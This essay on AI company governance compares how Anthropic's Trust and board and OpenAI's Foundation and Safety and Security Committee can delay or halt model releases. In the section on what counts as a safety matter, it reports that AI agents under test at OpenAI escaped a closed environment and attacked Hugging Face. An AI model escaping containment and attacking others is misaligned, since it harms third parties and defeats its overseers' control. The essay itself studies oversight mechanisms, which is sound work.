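The trustees can also request an external review of a Risk Report, and they approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Directors would find a critical review hard to ignore, but Anthropic's summary of this change mentions no duty to delay a release until the reviewers finish.

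These rights are less secure than the Trust's power to elect directors, because they come from a company policy, not the charter. Anthropic went from version 3.2 of the policy to version 3.4 in ten weeks. But it publishes the policy and a log of changes, so it could not easily drop the requirement for the trustees' approval without anyone noticing. Sharma also asks who would make sure Anthropic obtained the approvals before going ahead.

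### The board and its safety committee

Anthropic's board can halt any model release, because a majority of directors can order management to wait. According to TIME, Anthropic said in 2024 that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI".

Anthropic's management does not seem to need the board's permission before releasing a model. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, as saying he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If there is no such mandate, a release goes ahead unless the directors step in.

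The prospectus describes checks within the company. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what the model could do for cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma's account of this process mentions a safety and risk committee of the board, which "helps oversee" model safety and security.

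That wording suggests that the committee reviews decisions rather than makes them. According to KSL, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the Trust had elected. Neither Sharma nor KSL mentions a committee charter, which would normally set out the committee's powers. The board may have given the committee more authority in an unpublished resolution, but a majority of directors could ordinarily take it back. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has a written power to halt releases.

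Even without such a power, Narasimhan and Liddell could see worrying test results early and press the other directors to act. They would have two of the seven votes.

### A dispute over one model

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic's management plans to release a model in ten days. The Risk Report relies on filters rather than marginal risk, so the Trust has no approval right. The trustees hear about the plan at a briefing, decide that the testing was insufficient and advise a delay. Management declines, and all seven directors support that decision.

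The trustees can now replace directors, but apparently only three of the Trust's four on their own. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directly and nominates the fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. HeadTopics is a weak source, a news aggregator that gives the founders' 50.1% vote as 51%. But Sharma also mentions additional approval requirements for one of the Trust's seats, presumably the "trickier" one that thezvi noticed.

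HeadTopics reports that the founders are likely to control the nominating committee. If they do, Daniela Amodei's seat on it would be important, because the committee could stop the trustees from replacing the director whose vote they need.

If the trustees replace the other three Trust directors, the new directors vote for a delay and the three stockholder-elected directors vote against it, so the fourth Trust director decides the result. If that director still supports management, the delay fails by four votes to three, and the trustees cannot replace any of those four on their own. If the seat is empty, the vote is three to three and the delay also fails.

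The table gives estimated times for each step, based on Delaware's default rules and common practice. Anthropic's charter, bylaws or trust agreement may require longer notice.

| Step | Notice or vote needed | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn of the plan | A briefing, or an answer to a request | Same day | After the release |
| The trustees agree to act | Probably three of five trustees | One day | Never, if they stay divided |
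| The Trust replaces three directors | The Trust's written consent, with no advance notice | Same day | Months, to find candidates |
| The fourth Trust director backs a delay | That director's agreement, or the committee's consent to a replacement | Same day | Never |
| The board orders a delay | Notice of a meeting, then four of seven votes | Two days | A week or more, if the founders' side resists calling a meeting |
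| The board replaces a chief executive who refuses | Four of seven votes | Same meeting | Weeks, to find a successor |

In the fast case, the trustees secure the delay within three or four days, well before the release. But they need three replacements ready to start, and the Trust has been slow to fill seats. Anthropic released two major models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while Jay Kreps's former seat was empty. New directors would also need time to study the test results, because section 365(b) protects only informed decisions.

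The new directors would have to hold a meeting, because Delaware law lets a board act without one only if every director consents. Bylaws normally determine who can call a meeting and how much notice directors must get. If Anthropic's bylaws let only the chair or the chief executive call one, that power would belong to Daniela and Dario Amodei, whom the trustees would be opposing.

The founders could also go to court. Founder LLC, as holder of the Class F share, has its own right to enforce the trust agreement, according to Sharma, so it could claim that the trustees had misused their powers. Delaware's Court of Chancery can decide who validly sits on a board, and its judges often order a company to preserve the status quo until they rule. It is hard to predict whether a judge would let the release go ahead in the meantime.

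Management can release a finished model in minutes and could bring the release forward if it saw a dispute coming. A later board could still withdraw the model, as long as Anthropic had not let anyone download it. Withdrawing it would limit the damage but would not undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model's help.

### A threat, and whom it reaches

The Trust's influence over an ordinary release therefore comes from the threat of replacing directors. That threat may be quite effective with the three directors whom the trustees can replace quickly. Those directors have good reason to ask for more testing when the trustees are worried, and the public might never learn that the trustees had intervened.

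The trustees cannot use the threat of dismissal against the other four directors. They have to persuade at least one of them, most plausibly the fourth Trust director, whom the committee's consent rule protects from dismissal. That protection could make the director more independent of both the trustees and the founders, but it also means that the Trust's "majority" of the board includes someone the Trust cannot remove alone.

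Carrying out the threat would be damaging. A listed company generally has to announce a director's departure within four business days, so investors would soon learn that the trustees had removed three directors over a model. Employees might revolt, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. The founders and employees may also be able to overrule the Trust, if thezvi's reading of the prospectus is right.

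Money is a less convincing reason to give in. Sharma suggests that boards test whether their company could survive a 90-day delay. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of them. That averages about $11 billion to $16 billion every 90 days. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its existing models would keep earning revenue during a delay. Anthropic could therefore afford such a delay, although its share price might suffer.

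If the trustees decide not to use their power, outside stockholders have little chance of making them. Sharma explains that an investor or group suing to enforce the trust agreement must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and must keep that holding throughout the lawsuit. If 10 billion Class A shares counted toward the total, the group would need a billion shares, worth $83 billion at the offering price.

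## How the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the company's board

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's Trust elects four of that company's seven directors and apparently needs someone else's agreement to replace one of them. However, nine of the eleven people on the Foundation's board are also directors of OpenAI Group, so critics doubt that the Foundation would ever use its power to appoint directors against the company.

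### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, so its board could make business decisions, as it did when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI capped investors' profits, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes this structure as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

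News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. In December OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority stockholder.

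OpenAI reversed this part of the plan in May 2025. In a letter of 15 May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both accounts come from interested parties, but they agree that the officials were involved before the board changed its mind.

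OpenAI's recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025. Delaware approved OpenAI Group's 30-page charter at 8:07 that morning, according to the company-formation blog post *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its change to a for-profit business and lost, as Arroyo reported in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (2026).

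The nonprofit has less control than before. It no longer manages the business, so except on safety matters, it generally has to act through the directors it appoints or by withholding its approval. Not For Private Gain called the new arrangement a significant downgrade, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

### What the Class N stock controls

The Foundation's power comes from OpenAI's Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N stock. The main public account of the stock is the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. The Foundation's board can also remove them.

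Paragraph 7 adds consent rights. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it takes any of six actions.

| Action by OpenAI Group | What the Foundation can prevent |
|---|---|
| Amend its corporate governance guidelines | Weaker rules for the company's own board |
| Amend the charter article that states its public benefit | A change of mission |
| Agree to or complete a sale of the company or its material assets | A transfer of the business to a new owner |
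| Issue more OpenAI Class N stock | A second holder of the appointment power |
| Create or issue other stock that votes on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B | A rival group of voters |
| Amend the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of OpenAI Class N stock | The loss of its other rights |

The last right expressly covers changes made through a merger, which would otherwise be one way to avoid a class vote. The word "disproportionately" could allow an amendment that hurts every class equally, but the Foundation should still have its class vote under section 242.

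The exceptions for Class B are harder to explain. OpenAI Group can authorize more Class B stock, or issue it to pay for an acquisition, without the Foundation's approval. These exceptions would be unnecessary if Class B had no vote concerning directors. Since only the Foundation can appoint directors, the exceptions may relate to other stockholders' power to remove them.

The list leaves out most of what a company does. OpenAI Group doesn't need approval under paragraph 7 to set its budget, choose a chief executive, sign a military contract, lobby against a law or borrow $50 billion. If the Foundation objects to one of these decisions, it has to persuade the directors or replace them. (Safety decisions are an exception, because a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release.)

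Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval, and no amendment to its charter since the restructuring. Most of the people who would request approval also sit on the board that would grant it.

### When other stockholders can remove directors

The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them. OpenAI correctly says on its website that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time", but Not For Private Gain cites a provision in Article V of OpenAI Group's charter that also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months, or three of the present nine directors.

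Investors' vote on removing directors gives them more power than they would have under Delaware's default rule for directors elected by a single class, unless the charter requires cause for these removals. Not For Private Gain mentions no such requirement and warns that investors could use the vote against directors who seem too attached to the mission.

A two-thirds vote to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would be hard to win at present. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If these holdings have not changed and every share has one vote on removal, supporters of removal would need 66.7 of the other 74 percentage points, or about 90% of the stock that the Foundation does not own. Microsoft, or any other group with slightly more than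 7% of the company, could block the removal by voting with the Foundation.

Even if the investors won a removal vote, they could not choose the replacements. If they removed three directors for supporting an expensive delay, the Foundation would appoint all three replacements and could pick people with the same views. The investors would have to wait a year before they could remove three more. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders and other stockholders vote directly on who fills three of the seven seats.

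The Foundation can remove a director by a vote of its own board, without other stockholders' support. Not For Private Gain describes no yearly limit on these removals, so the Foundation could apparently replace all nine directors at once.

### Who can give up the stock

Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the OpenAI Class N stock. The appointment power in paragraph 2 and the consent rights in paragraph 7 last only while the Foundation holds that stock. If it no longer held the stock, the appointment power would presumably pass to other stockholders, unless the charter provides otherwise.

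The memorandum does not set a special majority for a decision to give up control. Under Delaware's default rules, six of the Foundation's eleven directors are enough for a meeting, and four of those six could carry a vote. The Foundation's bylaws may well require more. The directors would also have to show that giving up control served the mission, and they would probably have to notify officials first.

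The Foundation's board apparently chooses its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. The nonprofit's 2015 certificate, included in papers OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator, establishes it as a corporation without stock, and neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement gives an outside group a vote for the Foundation's board.

OpenAI's investors have no known way to override the Foundation's board, whereas Anthropic's stockholders reportedly can override its trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) calls people in such positions "agents without principals" and warns that they may achieve the opposite of their mission. The paper uses Anthropic as its example, but the warning seems to apply at least as much to OpenAI. If the Foundation's directors neglected their purpose, the main remedy would be a lawsuit by an attorney general.

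### The people on the two boards

OpenAI's account of its structure names eight Foundation directors. The OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, a date that comes from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its own board only. If nobody has left since, the Foundation has these eleven directors:

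| Foundation director | Background | Position at OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder of the AI company Sierra | Chair of the board |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Director and chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
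| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Head of the financial company BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Non-voting observer |

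Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and the memorandum bars the committee's chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board.

At the restructuring, seven of the eight Foundation directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's first new appointments, of Vélez and Vince, increased the overlap to nine of ten. Christiano's appointment then reduced it to nine of eleven.

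Paragraph 14 of the memorandum gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have at least one Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), seven weeks before the deadline.

It is slightly less certain that this satisfies California's wording. Paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, OpenAI had to move an existing director off the company's board, and Christiano, who was not yet a director, does not qualify. OpenAI's website supports this reading, because it describes a second Foundation director who will "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. If "current" means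 in office when the deadline arrives, Christiano qualifies. Delaware's announcement omits the word and requires only two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board.

OpenAI has met the Delaware version and probably the purpose of California's. A newcomer who has never been a director of OpenAI Group may be more independent than someone who has spent a year helping to run it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he isn't a complete outsider, but he was also one of the original trustees of Anthropic's Trust. According to CNMO科技, he wrote when he joined the Foundation that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

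### Could the Foundation dismiss the chief executive?

The nonprofit's board could once dismiss Altman by a simple majority. The bylaws that OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss him, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter relaying the analysis of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, so its account of the bylaws' exact wording warrants some caution.

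OpenAI Group has eight directors who are not employees. If the company's board alone voted on removing Altman, it would need two-thirds of those eight, which rounds up to six, so any three could block his removal.

The Foundation can get around this by replacing directors on OpenAI Group's board. Suppose four of that board's eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and the other four do not. The attempt fails because it needs six votes. On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano join the four who favor dismissal, giving them six of eleven votes. They remove two of Altman's supporters from OpenAI Group's board and appoint two people who favor dismissal. The company's board then has the six votes it needs and dismisses Altman.

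This would have failed before Christiano joined, because the four directors and Kolter would have had only five of ten votes on the Foundation's board. The example assumes that everyone attends, each person votes the same way on both boards, and the Foundation's bylaws require only a simple majority. It also assumes that two suitable people would join during a fight over the chief executive, and the events of 2023 might well deter candidates.

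### The dispute over whether control is real

Critics consider the Foundation's control largely illusory because it depends on people who also run the company. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". It would then mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

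OpenAI says it deliberately has the same directors on both boards to avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. Ordinary parent companies also often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board, and few people think this costs them control, but in those cases both companies usually seek profit. The Foundation exists partly for cases where profit and the mission conflict, and in those cases sharing directors is a weakness.

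The attorneys general relied on legal duties to deal with divided loyalty. Under paragraph 5 of the memorandum, Foundation directors must act to further the mission, with loyalty and care. Paragraph 21 requires everyone on both boards to take annual training in their duties in each role. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, so a person who sits on both boards should apply the same standard on each. Divided loyalty is therefore a greater problem on other matters.

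The company's board and the Foundation's board can judge lobbying by different standards. Suppose Congress is considering a law that would make AI developers pay for independent testing, costing OpenAI Group $2 billion a year. The company's directors may weigh that cost against the public benefit and decide to oppose the law. The Foundation's board must then ask whether opposing it furthered the mission and, if it did not, whether to replace the directors responsible. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be reviewing their own decision. Only Kolter and Christiano would not have voted on it, and they would need four of the others to form a majority.

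Training may help honest directors notice that their role has changed, but it would do less for a director who sincerely believes that whatever helps the company helps humanity. The company's chief compliance officer delivers the training with outside lawyers, so the Foundation's directors learn about their independence partly from an employee of the company they oversee. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers and how directors have handled actual conflicts.

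Directors' business ties add to the concern. Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but OpenAI Group's board decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. Altman is the only employee on the board, but Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business, for example through companies that are large customers or interests in the AI sector. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. Both men would have a reason to avoid a long dispute with a supplier, though this does not show that either would put sales ahead of the mission.

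The Foundation also had few staff of its own to oversee the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. When Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September, it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing OpenAI Group. During Musk's lawsuit, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role.

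A charter filed with the state and a signed agreement with California support the Foundation's appointment power, and its directors could use it immediately without asking investors, so "illusory" still goes too far. As the example of the chief executive shows, two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can change the outcome when the others disagree. They have much less influence when the others are united, as they probably usually are on a board that chooses its own members. Adding Foundation-only directors would do more to settle the dispute than more training would. Four more would give the Foundation's board fifteen members, six of them without a seat on the company's board.

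### A 26% stake and complete control

The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake in the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and entitles the Foundation to part of any increase in the company's value. The Foundation could apparently sell much of it to fund its charitable work and still choose the whole board. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake but appoints no directors.

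The stake has some effect on control. It makes it harder for other stockholders to win the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors, and it gives the Foundation a financial reason to want the company to do well. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. At that size, a 1% fall in the value of OpenAI Group would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in a year. A director who asked for a costly delay would therefore be reducing the Foundation's endowment.

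The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might benefit more from caution. The concern is reasonable, though a disaster caused by haste within those fifteen years could also make the warrant worthless.

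Anthropic's trustees do not have this problem, because the Trust's single share carries no economic rights. But the Trust also has no fortune to spend on making AI safer, whereas the Foundation funds AI resilience as one of its main grant areas.

### What a listing could change

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock market listing (Сизов, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, 2026). Dina gives 2027 as a possible date. In mid-October, Arroyo still described the listing as potential.

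Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would still appoint the board through its OpenAI Class N stock, and a buyer who acquired every other share could not elect a director. But companies usually rewrite their charters before they list, as Anthropic did. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's written approval to let public stockholders elect some of its directors. Bankers might argue that voting rights would raise the share price, which would benefit the Foundation. Anthropic's offering weakens that argument, since investors paid more than the expected range for stock with very little say. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's powers will survive.

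Dilution is a slower risk. The Foundation's percentage stake shrinks if OpenAI Group issues new shares and the Foundation buys none. This may already have happened, because a $200 billion stake is only about 23% of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2026. If the stake fell to 15%, opponents would need about 78% of the remaining stock to remove a director, compared with 90% at the restructuring, though the Foundation would still choose every replacement. Issuing shares to the public could also make such a campaign easier to organize, since a hostile investor could buy them on the open market.

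OpenAI Group would probably qualify as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Foundation has all the voting power to elect directors. Anthropic used that status to put its president on the committee that nominates directors. OpenAI has less freedom to do the same because paragraph 16 of the memorandum requires its audit, compensation and nominating committees to consist only of independent directors. As of September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that these committees existed or named their members. A prospectus would normally have to do both, and would also show which directors the board considers independent.

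## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can directly halt the release of a model. This is faster than replacing OpenAI Group's directors, which the Foundation can also do. Anthropic's trustees cannot directly halt an ordinary release. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describe the committee's authority, but much of the detail is in two documents that OpenAI had not published by September 2026.

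### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, when the nonprofit still managed the business. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Its first members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, who therefore advised the board on the safety of his own company's work. Paul Nakasone joined in June. In August, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust (OpenAI, 2024).

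After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent of management, according to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a Verge article. Altman left the committee, and Kolter became its chair. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director approves in writing without a meeting. Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, the committee keeps those powers, which include "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes for model development and deployment at the nonprofit and the companies it controls.

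The restructuring created a legal problem because a committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation. Paragraph 9 therefore requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

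An "effective approval right" could mean that OpenAI Group must wait for the committee's approval before it releases a model, or that it can release the model unless the committee objects. If the committee is slow or divided, the company can go ahead only under the second arrangement. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 suggests the first. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee's requests for more data "prior to final review" had delayed models, which would happen only if the company was waiting for the review.

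The contract would presumably settle the question. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it was still in place. The memorandum does not prove that the right was ever in place, because paragraph 9 only commits the parties to a future agreement. OpenAI promised to give California the contract promptly, so the attorney general's office should have a copy. Not For Private Gain had been asking OpenAI to publish the 2024 consent since the month after the restructuring.

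### Halting a model that meets the company's own standards

Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Those thresholds are presumably those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and matching them with safeguards. According to the blogger Alex Goryachev, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold under the framework. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from the committee.

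The thresholds in OpenAI's framework do not bind the committee, which is valuable because OpenAI writes them. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework specified no safeguards for a model at that level, so OpenAI had to devise them while preparing the release. OpenAI then judged its own safeguards sufficient. The committee could still have halted the release without showing that OpenAI had misapplied its framework.

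There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified that it had "formally requested a delay" twice and that nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony is good evidence, but he did not give the reasons for the requests, and he may have been describing events before the restructuring. Because nobody resisted, it is also unclear what would happen if the company refused.

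OpenAI explained its best-known delays of 2026 without mentioning the committee. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the company's training pauses that summer and Astra's delayed release, says "we" made the decisions and names no committee. When OpenAI withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. The committee may have been involved in any of these decisions, but nothing in these accounts indicates that it made them.

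### Considering only the mission

On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors must balance profit against other interests, as the board of any public benefit corporation must. On safety and security issues, however, the rule described in Paragraph 8 requires them to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain locates this rule in Article III of the company's charter.

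Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law permits such a rule by letting a charter limit how directors use their power or give part of it to someone else. OpenAI Group's rule also covers SSC members acting in that role. That coverage probably protects them, because people who take over a board's powers under section 141(a) also take over the matching duties. Without the rule, an investor might argue that Kolter had to weigh stockholders' profits before voting to halt a model.

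The rule may be open to legal challenge. Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance the three interests and makes no exception for charters, so an investor could argue that a charter cannot remove this statutory duty. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) allows charters to limit the board's discretion, and that investors bought their stock subject to this charter. The Court of Chancery's first ruling on the balancing duty, in *Drakes Landing*, did not concern such a clause.

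If a court struck down the rule, section 365(b) would still protect directors who delayed a model for safety reasons, provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest. The greater loss would be that directors could again count stockholders' profits as a reason to release a model.

In the earlier example, a developer would lose $3 billion in sales by taking six months to fix a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen. Anthropic's directors can weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors cannot count it as a loss to stockholders. They also cannot count the fall in the value of the Foundation's stake, because the Foundation is a stockholder too.

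Directors could still argue that the mission needs the money. Three billion dollars would pay for a lot of safety research, and a long delay might let a less careful competitor take the lead. A director who sincerely believes this can vote for the release without breaking the rule. The rule should help when the only argument for a release is that investors want it, and it requires directors to explain how the money would help humanity.

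The mission gives them little guidance on safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly refers to safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The Delaware Department of Justice reads the mission more generously, as including "the safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence. That reading could help an official who wanted to challenge a reckless release, but it comes from a press release and does not change the charter's wording.

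### Who decides what counts as a safety matter

The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. Not For Private Gain reads paragraph 8 as covering everything the committee's members do in that role. On this reading, the committee could bring a subject under the mission-only rule by taking it up. But its members act in that role only within the authority that the 2024 consent gives them, so the unpublished consent may limit which subjects the committee can bring under the rule.

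Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that harm people's mental health. The memorandum gives some support to a narrower view of the committee's role, because its promise to reduce risks to teenagers is in a separate paragraph that does not mention the committee.

The table gives the most likely answers for several kinds of decision, based on the public documents.

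| Decision by OpenAI Group | Within the committee's authority? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | Yes | Paragraph 11 expressly covers releases |
| Training or testing an unreleased model | Probably | Paragraph 9 covers model "development", but paragraph 11 mentions halting only a release |
| Supplying AI to the military | Unclear | It could be a question of safe deployment or an ordinary sale |
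| Cutting the budget for safety research | Unclear | It affects safety practices but is also a business decision |
| Lobbying against an AI safety law | Probably not | It is not model development or deployment |

The uncertainty about training and testing matters more now that a model can do serious damage before its release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee might have been able to stop the test as a "mitigation measure". However, the phrase "up to and including halting the release" could also mean that halting a release is the most the committee can require, and halting a release would not have prevented this attack.

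Management usually decides first what counts as a safety matter, because it chooses what to bring to the committee. If Kolter disagreed, he could raise the issue at a meeting of OpenAI Group's board. The contract may specify who resolves such a dispute. If it does not, the Foundation's board could pressure the company's directors by threatening to replace them.

### The chair and the other members

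Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to be a director of the Foundation and bars the chair from OpenAI Group's board. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. Kolter, the chair, can therefore hear the directors discuss a model's risks and expected revenue, but he cannot vote with them and does not owe the company's investors a director's duties.

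The committee's chair receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus any additional information the board gets about AI safety and security. The memorandum gives these rights only to the chair, but most of the other members get the same information because they are directors of OpenAI Group.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a current list of members. The four members after the 2024 changes were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and the committee still had four members in November 2025. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join them. If nobody has left, the committee has five members:

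| Member | Position at OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Director |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer |

Three of the five therefore also sit on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, which would raise the number to four, but the Foundation's announcement is the better source.

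If all five vote and a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need the support of one of the three company directors to halt a release. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed two. The company directors must consider only the mission in that vote, but some have other interests to set aside. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

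Christiano is the committee's second specialist in AI safety. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. The Foundation says that in his government job he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so he should not judge the same model for both the government and the committee.

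### If management withheld information

Paragraph 10 entitles Kolter only to information that the company's board receives, so it gives him no right to a worrying test result that management keeps from the board.

The committee's simplest response would be to refuse approval until the result arrived. This works if the company has to wait for approval and the committee knows that something is missing. The overlap between the boards also helps, because three committee members are directors of OpenAI Group. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets directors inspect a company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their position, and they can go to court if the company refuses. Kolter and Christiano, as observers, do not have that right.

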